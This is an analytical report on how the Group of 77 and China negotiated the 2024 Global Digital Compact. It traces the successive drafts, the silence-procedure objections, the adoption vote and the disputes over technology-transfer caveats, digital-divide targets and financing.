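# The Group of 77 and China in the negotiation of the 2024 Global Digital Compact

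## How was the Compact negotiated, and how did the Group take part?

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). UN member states adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, as the first annex to a longer text, the Pact for the Future. Its five objectives had already appeared in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), a draft from that July. The first is to close digital divides, meaning the gaps between and within countries in access to the Internet, devices, skills, data and computing power. The others are to widen the benefits of the digital economy, keep the digital space safe, open and respectful of human rights, advance data governance, and improve the international governance of AI.

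The Compact is not legally binding. According to the official record, the United Nations' *General Assembly Seventy-ninth session 3rd plenary meeting* (2024), delegates had before them a draft resolution containing the Pact and its annexes. On such matters, a General Assembly resolution is a recommendation, which governments neither sign nor ratify.

The Group of 77 and China (the Group) negotiated for the developing countries. Seventy-seven of them founded it in Geneva on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, and it has kept that number in its name as it has grown. *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024) counts more than 130 members, and the *Ministerial Declaration* (G77, 2024) by the Group's foreign ministers puts the membership at two thirds of the world's nations. China does not regard itself as a member but shares in the common positions,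 which is why the name includes "and China".

A different country chairs the Group each year and speaks for all its members. Cuba was chair when consultations on the Compact began, and its ambassador delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2023) on 30 January that year. Uganda was chair in 2024, when governments negotiated the text. Uganda's speakers ranged from a third secretary at working meetings to the prime minister at the summit.

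The chair reads out positions that the members have agreed beforehand. They work these out in the Group's own meetings. At one in Geneva, Iran's representative called for coordination on technology transfer and data (Iran's Foreign Ministry, *Statement Representative of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2024). Members can also speak for themselves, and sometimes they want more than the Group does, or something different.

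### From the outline to the second revision

Two ambassadors, the co-facilitators, chaired the talks and wrote the drafts. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden served throughout. Her first partner, from October 2022, was Claver Gatete of Rwanda, and Chola Milambo of Zambia took over from him in October 2023, as Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* recounts. (One entry in the same page's timeline pairs Rwanda with Zambia for 2023–2024. That is a slip: the Group's own statements greet Sweden and Rwanda in January 2023, and Sweden and Zambia a year later.)

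Zambia, like Rwanda, is a member of the Group, but a co-facilitator has to produce a text that all 193 UN members can accept. The Group objected to much of what Zambia and Sweden wrote. In April, it called the zero draft's caveats on technology transfer "unacceptable".

The negotiating year began on 12 and 13 February 2024, when about 50 governments and 50 speakers from other institutions read out three-minute statements. CircleID's *Digital Governance Discussion Group (DGDG)* (2024) described this as "not really a dialog". Governments alone were then to negotiate a draft in three rounds and finish by June.

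Godfrey Kwoba, Uganda's deputy permanent representative, set out the Group's procedural demands on the first day, in the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024). (The later statements have the same title but different dates.) Kwoba acknowledged the contributions of companies, experts and civil society but wanted member states to drive the process "throughout". He asked what would happen after the third reading (a round in which delegations go through the draft together). He explained that small delegations needed to know because they had to draw on expertise from many institutions at home. He also asked for adequate time between readings and, above all, between the first full draft and the first reading.

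The request for time matters more for a bloc than for a single state. A foreign ministry can settle its view of a paragraph in an afternoon, but the Group's chair has to get more than 130 governments to agree before commenting on it.

On 29 February the co-facilitators took comments on an outline. Marvin Ikondere, a third secretary at Uganda's mission, delivered the G77 statement, which made fourteen points. He ended by asking what part non-governmental stakeholders would have in the months ahead. The zero draft, the first full text, followed on 1 April. In a statement on 5 April, the Group welcomed the draft as well structured and asked the co-facilitators to postpone the first reading, then set for 12 April, so that delegations could consult their capitals.

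They held that reading on 2 and 3 May, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which follows UN negotiations (IISD, 2024). The Group therefore got about three more weeks, possibly because it had asked for them, though every other delegation had the same technical draft to study.

The Group used the time to write a joint reply. In DFRLab's *Internet governance interrupted* (2024), the Internet policy researcher Konstantinos Komaitis reported that the Group had spent more than a week coordinating in New York instead of answering country by country. Komaitis saw a leaked copy that named the country behind each edit. He found China's influence throughout, and was surprised that Mexico had proposed some of the most controversial language on Internet governance.

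Mexico, however, left the Group in 1994, when it joined the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The leaked document was therefore probably a compilation of several delegations' edits, some of which may not have come from the Group.

The co-facilitators issued the first revision (Rev. 1) on 15 May. In the G77 statement of 16 May, Ikondere applauded them for cutting the text from "more than 70 pages to 13 pages". The zero draft had also been 13 pages long, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. The 70 pages were most likely the zero draft with everyone's amendments written in, a stage that the published drafts don't show.

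Readings of Rev. 1 followed in June, and the Group proposed further amendments. According to a letter that Lucien (2024) forwarded to a mailing list, the co-facilitators still meant to reach consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's yearly July meeting on development goals. They released the second revision (Rev. 2) on 26 June. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) shows that Rev. 2 had softer language on several of the proposed new bodies and processes.

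### The silence procedure and the July objections

The co-facilitators handled Rev. 3 differently, circulating it on Friday 12 July under the silence procedure, which the General Assembly first used during the COVID-19 pandemic. A text counts as agreed under this procedure unless a delegation objects, or "breaks silence", before a deadline. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) explained that talks resume if a delegation objects. ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's domain names and addresses, gave the deadline as Tuesday 16 July at 15:00 New York time in its *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024). Because of the weekend, the Group had barely two working days to agree on a response, far less than the "adequate time" mentioned in Kwoba's speech.

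Several delegations objected before the deadline. Forty-five minutes after it passed, Disspain (2024), in *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, sent an ICANN mailing list the names of those who had objected: the Group, India, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the trio of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, "EC", and others. One subscriber asked whether "EC" meant the European Commission or Ecuador. Another asked for an official list, and an ICANN staff member replied that this was not public information.

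There are better accounts, but they are also second-hand. In DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of Internet policy, counted more than ten objectors and named the European Union, the United States, Russia and the Group. He dated the event to 17 July, a day later than the other accounts. Lynch, reporting for the news site Devex on 23 July, listed China, Russia and the United States among the governments that rejected the draft. It seems safe to say that the Group objected. Disspain's list names India separately even though India is a member of the Group, presumably because it had objections that the common position did not cover.

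None of these accounts gives the Group's reasons for objecting. Under the procedure, only paragraphs that someone had objected to would reopen. ICANN staff soon identified several of these, on Internet governance, Internet shutdowns and the role of existing Internet forums in following up the Compact. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, a blog post and so a weaker source, added the passages on AI and most of the chapter on follow-up.

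Attributing the Internet paragraphs to the Group is a reasonable guess, because Lynch had seen its June amendments, which gave governments at the UN a "leading role" in that field. The guess is much less certain for the chapters on AI and follow-up, since Kleinwächter reported Western criticism of them.

Outsiders had trouble following the negotiations. Civil society organisations complained on 19 July, in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), that the UN had not published Rev. 3, although it had published every earlier revision. The draft was on the UN's website by 23 August, when the South Centre (2024), a think tank of developing countries, consulted it there.

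### The fourth revision and the text of 6 September

According to Veni Markovski (2024) of ICANN, governments were to discuss the disputed passages on 19 August, though Kleinwächter gave the date as 17 August. Rev. 4 followed on 27 August, again under the silence procedure. Alexander (2024) circulated a copy to the same ICANN list the next morning. Kleinwächter reported there that the deadline was 29 August at 15:00, which gave delegations two days to object.

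Several states broke silence again, this time over Rev. 4. Kleinwächter wrote in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that Russia and individual members of the Group, including India, Eritrea and Iran, objected mainly to the references to human rights and the condemnation of Internet shutdowns. No available account reports an objection by the Group as a whole, and one would have been surprising given how far its members differ on human rights. Surasky had already reported clashes inside the Group after the July objections.

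The co-facilitators then made two small changes and sent the text, dated 6 September, to the President of the General Assembly. They weakened the passage on shutdowns and, elsewhere, replaced the word "abuse" with "exploitation". The exchange that began with Alexander's *Latest on GDC* (2024) revealed both changes. In it, a US State Department official confirmed that only two paragraphs had changed and added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact. They already had enough to do with the Pact, on which IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) reported that states had also broken silence. No source reports that the Group objected to this last version either.

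### Why a matching change proves little

The Compact was negotiated behind closed doors, so the evidence of what the Group achieved is limited to the successive drafts, the chair's statements and a few leaks. Even at the time, nobody outside the talks knew what states had been fighting over, so DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) inferred it by comparing Rev. 4 with Rev. 3. Such a comparison is good evidence of where the text changed but not of who got it changed, since different delegations often wanted the same thing.

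On 29 February 2024, the Group asked for a reference to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN summit of 2003 and 2005 whose outcomes still frame UN digital policy. Iran and Nigeria, which are members of the Group, and Switzerland, which is not, made the same request that day, according to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024).

On 5 April the Group said that states should consider proposals for new UN bodies only where they filled gaps or reinforced existing arrangements, and pointed to the UN's shortage of cash. Rev. 2 toned down several of the proposals. In the *EU Statement* (2024) of 1 July, the European Union's ambassador welcomed the new wording and refused to support centralised structures that sidelined non-governmental stakeholders. A confidential American paper that Lynch obtained called any new panels, funds or mechanisms premature.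 The Group, the EU and the United States had quite different aims, but each could have claimed credit for the change. The co-facilitators may also simply have seen that the stronger version would not pass.

The weakened passage on shutdowns is the closest the evidence comes to showing that objections changed the text. Named states objected to the passage on or just before 29 August, and eight days later it was one of only two things that had changed. But the objectors included Russia, and the Group members who joined it did so under their own names.

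### Adoption

On the morning of 22 September, Russia tried to amend the whole package by adding a paragraph, based on Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, that would bar the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. IISD (2024) lists six co-sponsors: Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. All except Belarus belong to the Group. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) does not list Venezuela as a sponsor but reports that it urged support for the amendment from the floor.

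The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, replied with a motion of no action, which asks the Assembly not to decide on a proposal. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so the Assembly never voted on the amendment. Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, all members of the Group, cast five of the seven votes against the motion. China abstained, as did Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

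Still, only about 60 UN members are outside the Group, so at least 80 of the 143 votes must have come from inside it. Blocs are usually less united than their spokesmen suggest. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reported that all 54 African nations opposed Russia, but Sudan voted with Russia and Algeria abstained.

The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus. A state that dislikes a text can let it pass but dissociate itself from the consensus on the record. TASS reported that Russia did so. According to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, Argentina did too. Argentina belongs to the Group and had aligned itself with the chair's statement in February, if the machine-generated meeting report in Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024) is right.

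Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, gave the Group's statement the same day, 22 September. She picked out two results of the Compact, a yearly global dialogue on AI governance under UN auspices and a process towards international arrangements for governing data. The regret she expressed was about the Pact, which in the Group's view did too little to make developed countries provide money, technology and training for dealing with climate change. She acknowledged that the Pact and its annexes "might not be simple solutions".

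Five days later the Group's foreign ministers held their annual meeting in New York. In their declaration of 27 September, they called on developed countries to provide more support, especially in technology transfer, capacity-building and financing.

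## What did the Group want on technology transfer, and what did it get?

The foreign ministers asked for technology transfer on 27 September, as the Group had done since the first day of the talks. Technology transfer here means passing technology, and the knowledge needed to use it, from developed to developing countries. It can take the form of a licence, a joint venture, a training programme or the release of source code. In the G77 statement of 12 February, Kwoba complained that the co-facilitators had left the subject out of their issues paper, a summary of the previous year's discussions. The Group had repeatedly asked them to treat technology transfer as a theme of the whole Compact.

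The Group asked for technology transfer "on favorable terms", which in practice means more cheaply or with fewer conditions than a commercial buyer would get. It also asked governments to consider an international technology framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies, help them build their own production, and direct research towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals of the UN's 2030 Agenda. Kwoba listed "ending technological monopoly" among the Group's priorities. He also named unilateral coercive measures, the Group's term for economic sanctions that the UN has not authorised, as an obstacle to obtaining technology.

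The framework was the most ambitious of these ideas and the least developed. Kwoba did not explain who would run it, or what preferential access would mean for a company that owned the patents. The Group did not bring it up again in its statements of 29 February and 5 April. The Group may have kept pressing for it in writing, since Kwoba mentioned "specific proposals" in a submission from the year before.

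### The caveats and the 2030 Agenda

The zero draft of 1 April, in Digital Watch's copy, included technology transfer at three points in the chapter on the digital economy. Paragraph 16 counted technology transfers as part of digital access. In paragraph 19(c), governments would commit to promote "knowledge-sharing and technology transfer initiatives". Paragraph 17 was more guarded. Under it, laws and policies that encourage innovation were supposed to support "the voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms".

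UN drafters use "on mutually agreed terms" to make a transfer depend on the consent of whoever holds the technology. They add "voluntary" to make clear that nobody is obliged to transfer anything.

The Group replied in a statement on 5 April, complaining of "excessive caveating" that went beyond the 2030 Agenda and was "unacceptable to the Group". This is the clearest red line in its published statements on the Compact. Elsewhere in the statement, the Group said what it "would have appreciated" or asked for clarification. The complaint concerned two caveats in one sentence, however, so "excessive" was a strong word.

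Was the Group right about the 2030 Agenda? Only about half right. Two SDG targets matter here:

- Target 17.6 is about cooperation on science, technology and innovation. In it, governments agreed to enhance knowledge-sharing "on mutually agreed terms".
- Target 17.7 is about the transfer of environmentally sound technologies to developing countries "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed".

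Neither target contains the word "voluntary", so the Group had a good case against that word. But both refer to mutual agreement, and one uses the exact phrase the Group called unacceptable.

A better version of the complaint is that the zero draft called for mutually agreed terms without saying that they should also be favourable, as target 17.7 of the Sustainable Development Goals does. But target 17.7 covers only environmentally sound technologies, so the Group could not use it to show that governments had already agreed to favourable terms for software, chips or AI.

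### How the wording changed

The table shows the wording in the principles and the digital economy chapter, the only parts of the zero draft and Rev. 1 that mention technology transfer.

| Text | Passages on technology transfer | With "voluntary" | With "on mutually agreed terms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | 16, 17, 19(c) | 17 | 17 |
| Rev. 1, May | 18, 19, 21(e) | none | all three |
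| Rev. 2, June | 18, 19, 21(e) | none | all three |
| Rev. 3, July | 8(l), 18, 19, 21(f) | none | all four |
| Adopted text, September | 8(l), 18, 19, 21(f) | none | all four |

Both important changes came in Rev. 1, which Digital Watch also reproduces. The co-facilitators deleted "voluntary", as the Group had asked six weeks earlier, but they also added "on mutually agreed terms" to the two passages that had lacked it. The wording of all three passages stayed the same in Rev. 2.

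The changes may have been a trade in which developing countries got one caveat removed and developed countries got the other added in more places. But no published document shows who asked for the additions, and the co-facilitators could have made them on their own initiative to make the three passages consistent.

The deletion of "voluntary" mattered less than it might seem, because a transfer on mutually agreed terms already needs the owner's agreement. However, "on mutually agreed terms" arguably still allows a country to oblige foreign companies to share technology with a local partner and leave only the price to negotiation, which "voluntary" would have ruled out.

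In 2025, governments were negotiating a 20-year review of WSIS. The European Union's *Zero Draft* (2025), a marked-up copy of the text under discussion, refers to the "voluntary transfer on mutually agreed terms" of technology. The same paragraph has neither caveat in a copy with comments from the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2025), so the EU almost certainly added both. The Group had rejected the same two caveats in April 2024. This makes the EU a plausible source of the wording in the Compact, but doesn't prove that the wording came from the EU.

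The Group made its clearest gain in Rev. 3, which added principle 8(l). In it, governments promised to "enhance partnerships" so that developing countries would get the means to carry out the Compact, including money, training and "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". The list of principles is introduced as "cross-cutting", the word the Group had used on 5 April for what it wanted. But the promise to enhance partnerships does not commit governments to transferring any technology, and the AI chapter still does not mention technology transfer.

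The principle may also have replaced a sentence about means of implementation, which was near the start of Rev. 2 but is not in the United Nations text of Rev. 3. The Group broke silence on Rev. 3, so the new principle was not enough to win its agreement to the whole draft, whatever its reasons were.

The result is poor by the standard the Group set in April. The zero draft had three passages on technology transfer, one with the condition "on mutually agreed terms" and two with no condition. The adopted text has four, and all of them include that phrase.

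### Consent, ownership and patents

The EU did not explain its edit, but the usual argument for such wording is that companies own most digital technology, so a government that promised to transfer it would have to buy it or force the owners to part with it. Companies that expected to lose control of their inventions would also have less reason to invest in new ones, or to take them to countries where the law might not protect them.

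Paragraph 19 of the Compact reflects this view. It describes technology transfer as following from good laws, skilled people and consumer confidence. It refers to such conditions "at international and national levels", so it does not make developing countries solely responsible for creating them. But it presents transfer as a form of investment that a country attracts, whereas the Group saw it as support that developed countries owed.

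Ikondere replied for the Group in a G77 statement of 7 February on the technology chapter of the main Pact, calling for recognition that "flexibilities to intellectual property rights" were very important for facing future global shocks. The best-known flexibility is the compulsory licence, by which World Trade Organization rules allow a government to let someone else use a patented invention without the owner's consent, as long as the owner is paid. Such a licence is the opposite of mutual agreement, which explains why three or four words in a non-binding text could be so contentious. If every transfer needs the owner's consent, a country with little money and no technology to offer in return has to accept the owner's terms or go without the technology.

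However, patent flexibilities were designed with products like medicines in mind, where the patent discloses how to make them. Much digital technology is protected by secrecy or by the cost of the computers it runs on. A compulsory licence would not give the licensee source code, trained staff or a data centre.

Intellectual property came up in the talks, according to an April 2025 South Centre brief by Aishwarya Narayanan, which lists it with technology transfer among the historical disagreements between North and South that resurfaced there. Narayanan was attached to the International Trade Centre's New York office during the summit and so was closer to events than most commentators. But neither the zero draft nor Rev. 1 mentions intellectual property, and neither do the adopted passages on technology transfer.

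Some civil society groups wanted a human rights condition on transfers. Global Partners Digital's *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) asked for language against the risks of transferring digital technologies in ways that breach human rights law. Two governments can agree on the sale of a face-recognition system without involving the people it will be used on. The Compact's passages on transfer include no human rights safeguard of this kind, though its human rights chapter applies to digital technologies in general.

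### Monopolies, preferential access and sanctions

The Group did somewhat better on monopolies. The zero draft had no principle on the subject. In Rev. 1 the co-facilitators added principle 8(f), which makes inclusion in the digital economy depend on "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This wording is striking for a UN consensus text, and it remained in every later revision. The phrase "technological capacity" makes the principle broader than ordinary competition policy, since capacity can be concentrated in a few countries as well as in a few companies.

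The principle is only a partial answer, because it does not specify who should tackle these concentrations, or how. The commitments that come closest to putting it into practice are about small businesses and fair competition. It is also unclear whether the Group brought the principle about. The Group had complained of monopolies three times in February, but it did not mention them on 5 April, when it commented on a draft that lacked any such principle. The EU, which regulates large platforms at home, could also have wanted it.

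Another addition to Rev. 1 is more likely to have come from the Group, because it closely follows the Group's wording. On 5 April the Group asked for the Compact to foster an "open, fair, inclusive, and non-discriminatory environment for digital development". The zero draft had no such commitment, but paragraph 21(a) of Rev. 1 committed governments to foster an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment for all".

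It is less clear what the Group gained from this. When states call for "non-discriminatory" treatment, they can be objecting to export bans and the exclusion of foreign suppliers. In Rev. 2, the co-facilitators extended the sentence to describe an environment in which smaller businesses could "access and compete in the digital economy", which made it read mostly as a promise to small firms.

Preferential access and the technology framework fared worst. Neither appears in the zero draft, Rev. 1 or the adopted passages on technology transfer, nor do the "favorable terms" of February. Rev. 3 perhaps came closest to preference, with governments committing to "prioritize access to satellite orbits, taking into account the needs of developing countries". In the final text they promise only to "promote equitable access".

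The Group raised sanctions in all three of its statements on the Compact between February and April, though more mildly than it did the caveats. Its members include Cuba, Iran and Syria, where American sanctions had long kept people from buying some software, cloud services and equipment. On 12 February, Kwoba called for states to refrain from "promulgating and applying any unilateral economic, financial or trade measures". Those words are from paragraph 30 of the 2030 Agenda, but there they apply only to measures "not in accordance with international law" and the UN Charter that hold back development. Kwoba left out that qualification, although in April the Group accused the co-facilitators of adding caveats that the 2030 Agenda did not have.

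The zero draft and Rev. 1 do not mention sanctions. The difficulties that Rev. 1 recognises, in its second paragraph, are "pressing development needs and limited resources", and Rev. 3 uses the same words.

Rev. 3, a late draft, added a possibly related commitment by governments to "maintain stable and resilient supply chains of global digital products and services". This closely resembles a line in the data security initiative that China launched in 2020, and China had an obvious interest in it because the United States was restricting its access to advanced chips. If the commitment came from China, it would be the closest the Compact comes to opposing unilateral measures. But countries on all sides worry about supply chains, and a Western government could read it as a warning against relying on China.

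In the G77 statement of 29 February, Ikondere also asked that the Compact's follow-up monitor whether developing countries were receiving technology, training and money. The zero draft and Rev. 1 provided for regular progress reports by the Secretary-General. Under the zero draft, these could cover financial pledges, but neither draft provided for a count of technology transfers.

### The votes on resolution 79/194

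Two months after the summit, states had to decide how much of the Compact to repeat in a yearly resolution on information and communications technologies. The Group sponsors this resolution in the Second Committee, the General Assembly's committee for economic and financial questions. The UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2024) contains the committee's record.

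Uganda's delegation first introduced the draft for the Group on 13 November. The revised version contains "on mutually agreed terms" at least five times, including in a paragraph on the Compact that follows principle 8(l) almost word for word. Some of the other instances may be left over from earlier years, since much of this resolution's text passes from one session to the next, and the sponsors had presumably made concessions before the vote. But the Group still put its name to the phrase seven months after its April statement, so that statement was probably an opening position rather than a red line, at least on this phrase.

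The dispute was over other parts of the Compact. Hungary, on behalf of the EU, proposed adding that digital cooperation rests on international law, including human rights law, as governments had agreed in the Compact. The amendment the UN General Assembly circulated left the Group's clause on technology transfer unchanged. The committee rejected the amendment on 26 November by 100 votes to 66, with one abstention. More than ten members of the Group, including South Africa, Chile and Colombia, voted with the EU.

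The United States then tried to have the resolution repeat the Compact's description of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on Internet policy, as the "primary multi-stakeholder platform" for such issues. The committee rejected this by 107 votes to 57, with five abstentions. It then adopted the resolution, and the General Assembly followed on 19 December, as resolution 79/194.

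Narayanan cites this resolution as the most prominent case of states' discomfort with repeating language from the Compact, and takes it as a reason to doubt how widely they accept the Compact's commitments. The votes suggest a narrower discomfort, since most of the Group was willing to repeat the language it liked, including the promise of technology, but refused the sentences that Western states liked. The wording on technology transfer was among the few parts of the text that neither side tried to change.

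A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2025) includes the sentence on human rights law, but its paragraph on carrying out the Compact no longer mentions technology transfer.

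## What did the Group want on the digital divide and financing, and what did it get?

In its statement of 5 April, the Group warned that developing countries would find the zero draft's goals hard to reach without technology transfer, money and training, which UN drafters collectively call "means of implementation". Most of what the Group wanted on the digital divide followed from this concern.

In the G77 statement of 29 February, Ikondere asked the co-facilitators to make the divides between countries a priority, "in addition to within countries". The distinction matters for financing because a government can help narrow the gap between its own cities and villages by taxing and spending, but a gap between countries is an argument for help from abroad.

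Ikondere also wanted the Compact to promote the right to development, contain measurable commitments, and provide for monitoring of the support developing countries receive. On 5 April the Group added that the zero draft had many commitments but did not make clear who was responsible for them.

The Group asked for measurable goals in February, and it began its 5 April statement by welcoming those in the zero draft. But in the last point of the same statement, it complained that the goals appeared "selectively" and asked where they came from and how the co-facilitators had chosen them.

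The Group did not quite contradict itself, because asking for the source of a number is different from opposing it. Most of the goals measured results inside countries, such as the price of broadband, and a poor government would have to achieve those results with or without help. In February the Group had also wanted to measure the help such governments received.

### Development and North-South cooperation

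The zero draft of 1 April already committed governments to close digital divides "within and between states", so the Group got the mention of divides between countries that it wanted, but not the priority. Rev. 2 made the point slightly more strongly by calling the divides a particular challenge for developing countries.

The co-facilitators broadened the development principle, 8(b), in two revisions. In Digital Watch's copy of the zero draft, it was "development-focused" and promised targeted efforts for the least developed countries, landlocked countries and small island states. In Rev. 1 the co-facilitators renamed it "development-oriented" and added the eradication of poverty. In Rev. 2 they extended it to developing countries in general and to "the specific challenges facing middle-income countries".

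That last addition is useful to many of the Group's members, because countries tend to lose access to grants and cheap loans as their average income rises, even if many of their people are still poor and offline. But the Group did not mention middle-income countries in its statements of 29 February and 5 April, so the addition may have come from individual members.

The right to development, which the General Assembly proclaimed in 1986, entered the text in Rev. 1 as part of principle 8(c) on human rights. Developing countries often read it as giving rich countries a duty to cooperate, which Western governments have resisted. The Group had asked for it at the start of the chapter on commitments, where it would have applied to all of them. In the adopted text it comes last in a list, after the rights of children and of persons with disabilities. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global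 Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* also affirms the right in the main Pact, so including it in the Compact was hardly a special concession.

The Group has a stronger claim to credit for the references to North-South cooperation, meaning support from developed to developing countries. South-South cooperation takes place among developing countries, and triangular cooperation adds support from a developed country or an international organisation. In February, Ikondere called South-South and triangular cooperation "complementary" to North-South cooperation. The Group is concerned that rich countries may treat South-South cooperation as a substitute for their own aid.

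The zero draft nevertheless encouraged only South-South and triangular cooperation in its chapters on the digital economy and AI. On 16 April, Adonia Ayebare, Uganda's ambassador, told the negotiators of the main Pact that North-South cooperation was "the main channel of development financing", according to the G77 transcript. A month later, the co-facilitators added "North-South" before the other two in both chapters of Rev. 1.

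The timing and the exact match make this one of the more plausible gains for the Group, but it has little to do with money. The commitment in paragraph 21(g) of the adopted text is to encourage cooperation among universities, research institutes and companies.

### What happened to the numbers

The zero draft had six numerical goals on connectivity, skills and data that bear on the digital divide, but only one is in the adopted text.

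| Goal for 2030 | Zero draft | Last draft known to have the figure | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of entry-level broadband | Under 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent | Rev. 2 | "accessible to the widest section of the population" |
| Internet speed | At least 10 Mb/s | Rev. 1 | "sufficient speeds" |
| Basic digital skills | 80 percent of women and men | Rev. 2 | "as many as possible" |
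| Intermediate or advanced skills | At least 60 percent | Rev. 2 | No figure |
| Funding for development data | 50 percent more | Rev. 3 | "predictable financing" |
| Data for monitoring the SDGs | 50 percent more | Kept throughout | 50 percent more |

The numerical target for speed was the first to be removed. Digital Watch's copy of Rev. 1 still has 10 Mb/s, but Rev. 2 has governments aim for speeds that "enable meaningful use of the Internet". There is a reasonable case for this change, since a speed that is adequate in 2024 may be too slow by 2030. This reasoning doesn't apply to the target for broadband prices, which the zero draft set as a share of income and so would have adjusted as incomes changed.

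The price goal was demanding. The UN Broadband Commission already had a target price of 2 percent of average income, which more than half of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had not met in 2023, according to Bot Populi, a website that publishes on digital justice. The zero draft instead used the average income of the poorest 40 percent. Where those people receive a fifth of national income, their average income is half the national average, so the target price would be half the Commission's.

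Rev. 3 dropped both the price and skills goals, and no published document shows who objected to them. A government already missing the easier target had an obvious reason to want the harder one removed. Donor governments also had a reason, because a poor country that misses an agreed target can ask for money to reach it.

The United Nations text of Rev. 3 also lacks Rev. 2's aim of designing digital infrastructure for net-zero emissions by 2050. Delegations may therefore have been uncomfortable with numerical goals in general, not only those on the digital divide.

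The remaining commitment is to set goals elsewhere. Under paragraph 11(a), governments are to "develop and strengthen" targets and indicators for connectivity and put them into their development strategies. The zero draft would have had them "agree common targets". Rev. 2 dropped the word "common", which makes it easier for each country to choose a target that suits it.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *A New Era in Digital Governance* is more favorable and describes the connectivity commitments as "concrete, measurable, and actionable". This is fair for some of them, since anyone can check in 2030 whether all people are online and whether every school and hospital has a connection. It is much less convincing for affordable broadband, which the Center also counts among the explicit commitments, because the Compact no longer contains a price to check it against.

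### Who provides the money

The Group came closest to getting a general statement on financing in Rev. 2. The second paragraph of that draft, in the United Nations copy, included the sentence "Closing digital divides will require adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation." Predictability matters because a network or a training programme takes years to build, while donors often decide on aid a year at a time.

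The sentence on "the required means of implementation" did not oblige anyone to pay, but it set a standard by which the Group could later have called the support inadequate. The co-facilitators removed it in Rev. 3, the draft that added principle 8(l) on partnerships. That principle is closer to a commitment because it describes something governments will do, but it sets no standard for judging whether support is adequate.

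Donors do not seem to have objected to the wording itself, since in the main Pact they called for "increased adequate, predictable and sustainable funding" for the UN's own development work.

The goal of a 50 percent increase in funding for development data lasted longer. This money pays for censuses, surveys and the statistical offices that run them. The figure was still in Rev. 3, and the text of 6 September differed from Rev. 4 in only two paragraphs, neither about data, so the co-facilitators must have removed it in Rev. 4. In the adopted text, governments say they "will scale up predictable financing" but not by how much. They kept the goal of having 50 percent more data.

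Developing countries did gain from the rewriting of that paragraph. Rev. 2 and Rev. 3 had described the extra funding as "including through mobilization of domestic resources", meaning countries should raise part of it themselves. The adopted text replaced that phrase with "from all sources".

The Group also got recognition of two needs. Since Rev. 1, the connectivity chapter has recognised that getting everyone online will take more investment "in developing countries". Since Rev. 2, the skills chapter has recognised the need to "scale up international cooperation and financing" for training there.

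The text became vaguer about who should provide technical assistance. The zero draft called on governments and on regional and multilateral organisations to provide it where countries asked for it. From Rev. 2 onwards, the text called on "all stakeholders" instead.

Two paragraphs of the adopted text deal with financing in general. In 11(b), governments commit to develop "innovative and blended financing mechanisms and incentives" to connect the 2.6 billion people who were then offline. Paragraph 67 calls on governments to make digital projects part of their development aid and to allocate more to them, and invites companies and philanthropists to "consider financial pledges". It names no donor, sum or deadline. (The only sum in the zero draft was for a proposed AI fund.)

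### Blended finance and its critics

Blended finance uses public or charitable money to attract private investors to projects they would otherwise avoid. A public lender may accept a lower return than the private investors, guarantee their loans or agree to take the first losses.

Suppose a rural network costs $100 million and earns 8 percent a year, but private investors want 12 percent, so they won't build it on their own. If a development bank puts in $40 million and accepts a 2 percent return, it takes $0.8 million of the yearly $8 million. The remaining $7.2 million gives the investors 12 percent on their $60 million, so the network can go ahead.

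The main argument for relying on private investment is that it adds to what public money can build. In the example, $40 million of public money helps build a $100 million network, but would build less than half of it alone. Aid budgets are limited and, as the main Pact acknowledges, many developing countries already have debts they cannot sustain. Telephone companies also know how to build and run networks.

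Under this arrangement, the bank gives up most of its return so that the investors can have theirs. The arrangement works only where customers can pay enough for the network to earn something, so a village where hardly anyone can afford a subscription needs a grant instead.

Bot Populi criticised the Compact on these grounds while Rev. 4 was under negotiation. It objected to treating private investment as the "holy grail" of digital infrastructure and called for international commitments of public money. It suggested official aid, a tax on financial transactions, and a "digital development tax", an idea from the UN Secretary-General that would require large platform companies to help pay for connecting people.

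Its evidence comes from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. In 2023, only 5 percent of the world's people lived outside mobile broadband coverage, but another 38 percent had coverage and did not use it. In Africa, the number of people who had coverage but did not use it rose between 2014 and 2020, even as coverage improved.

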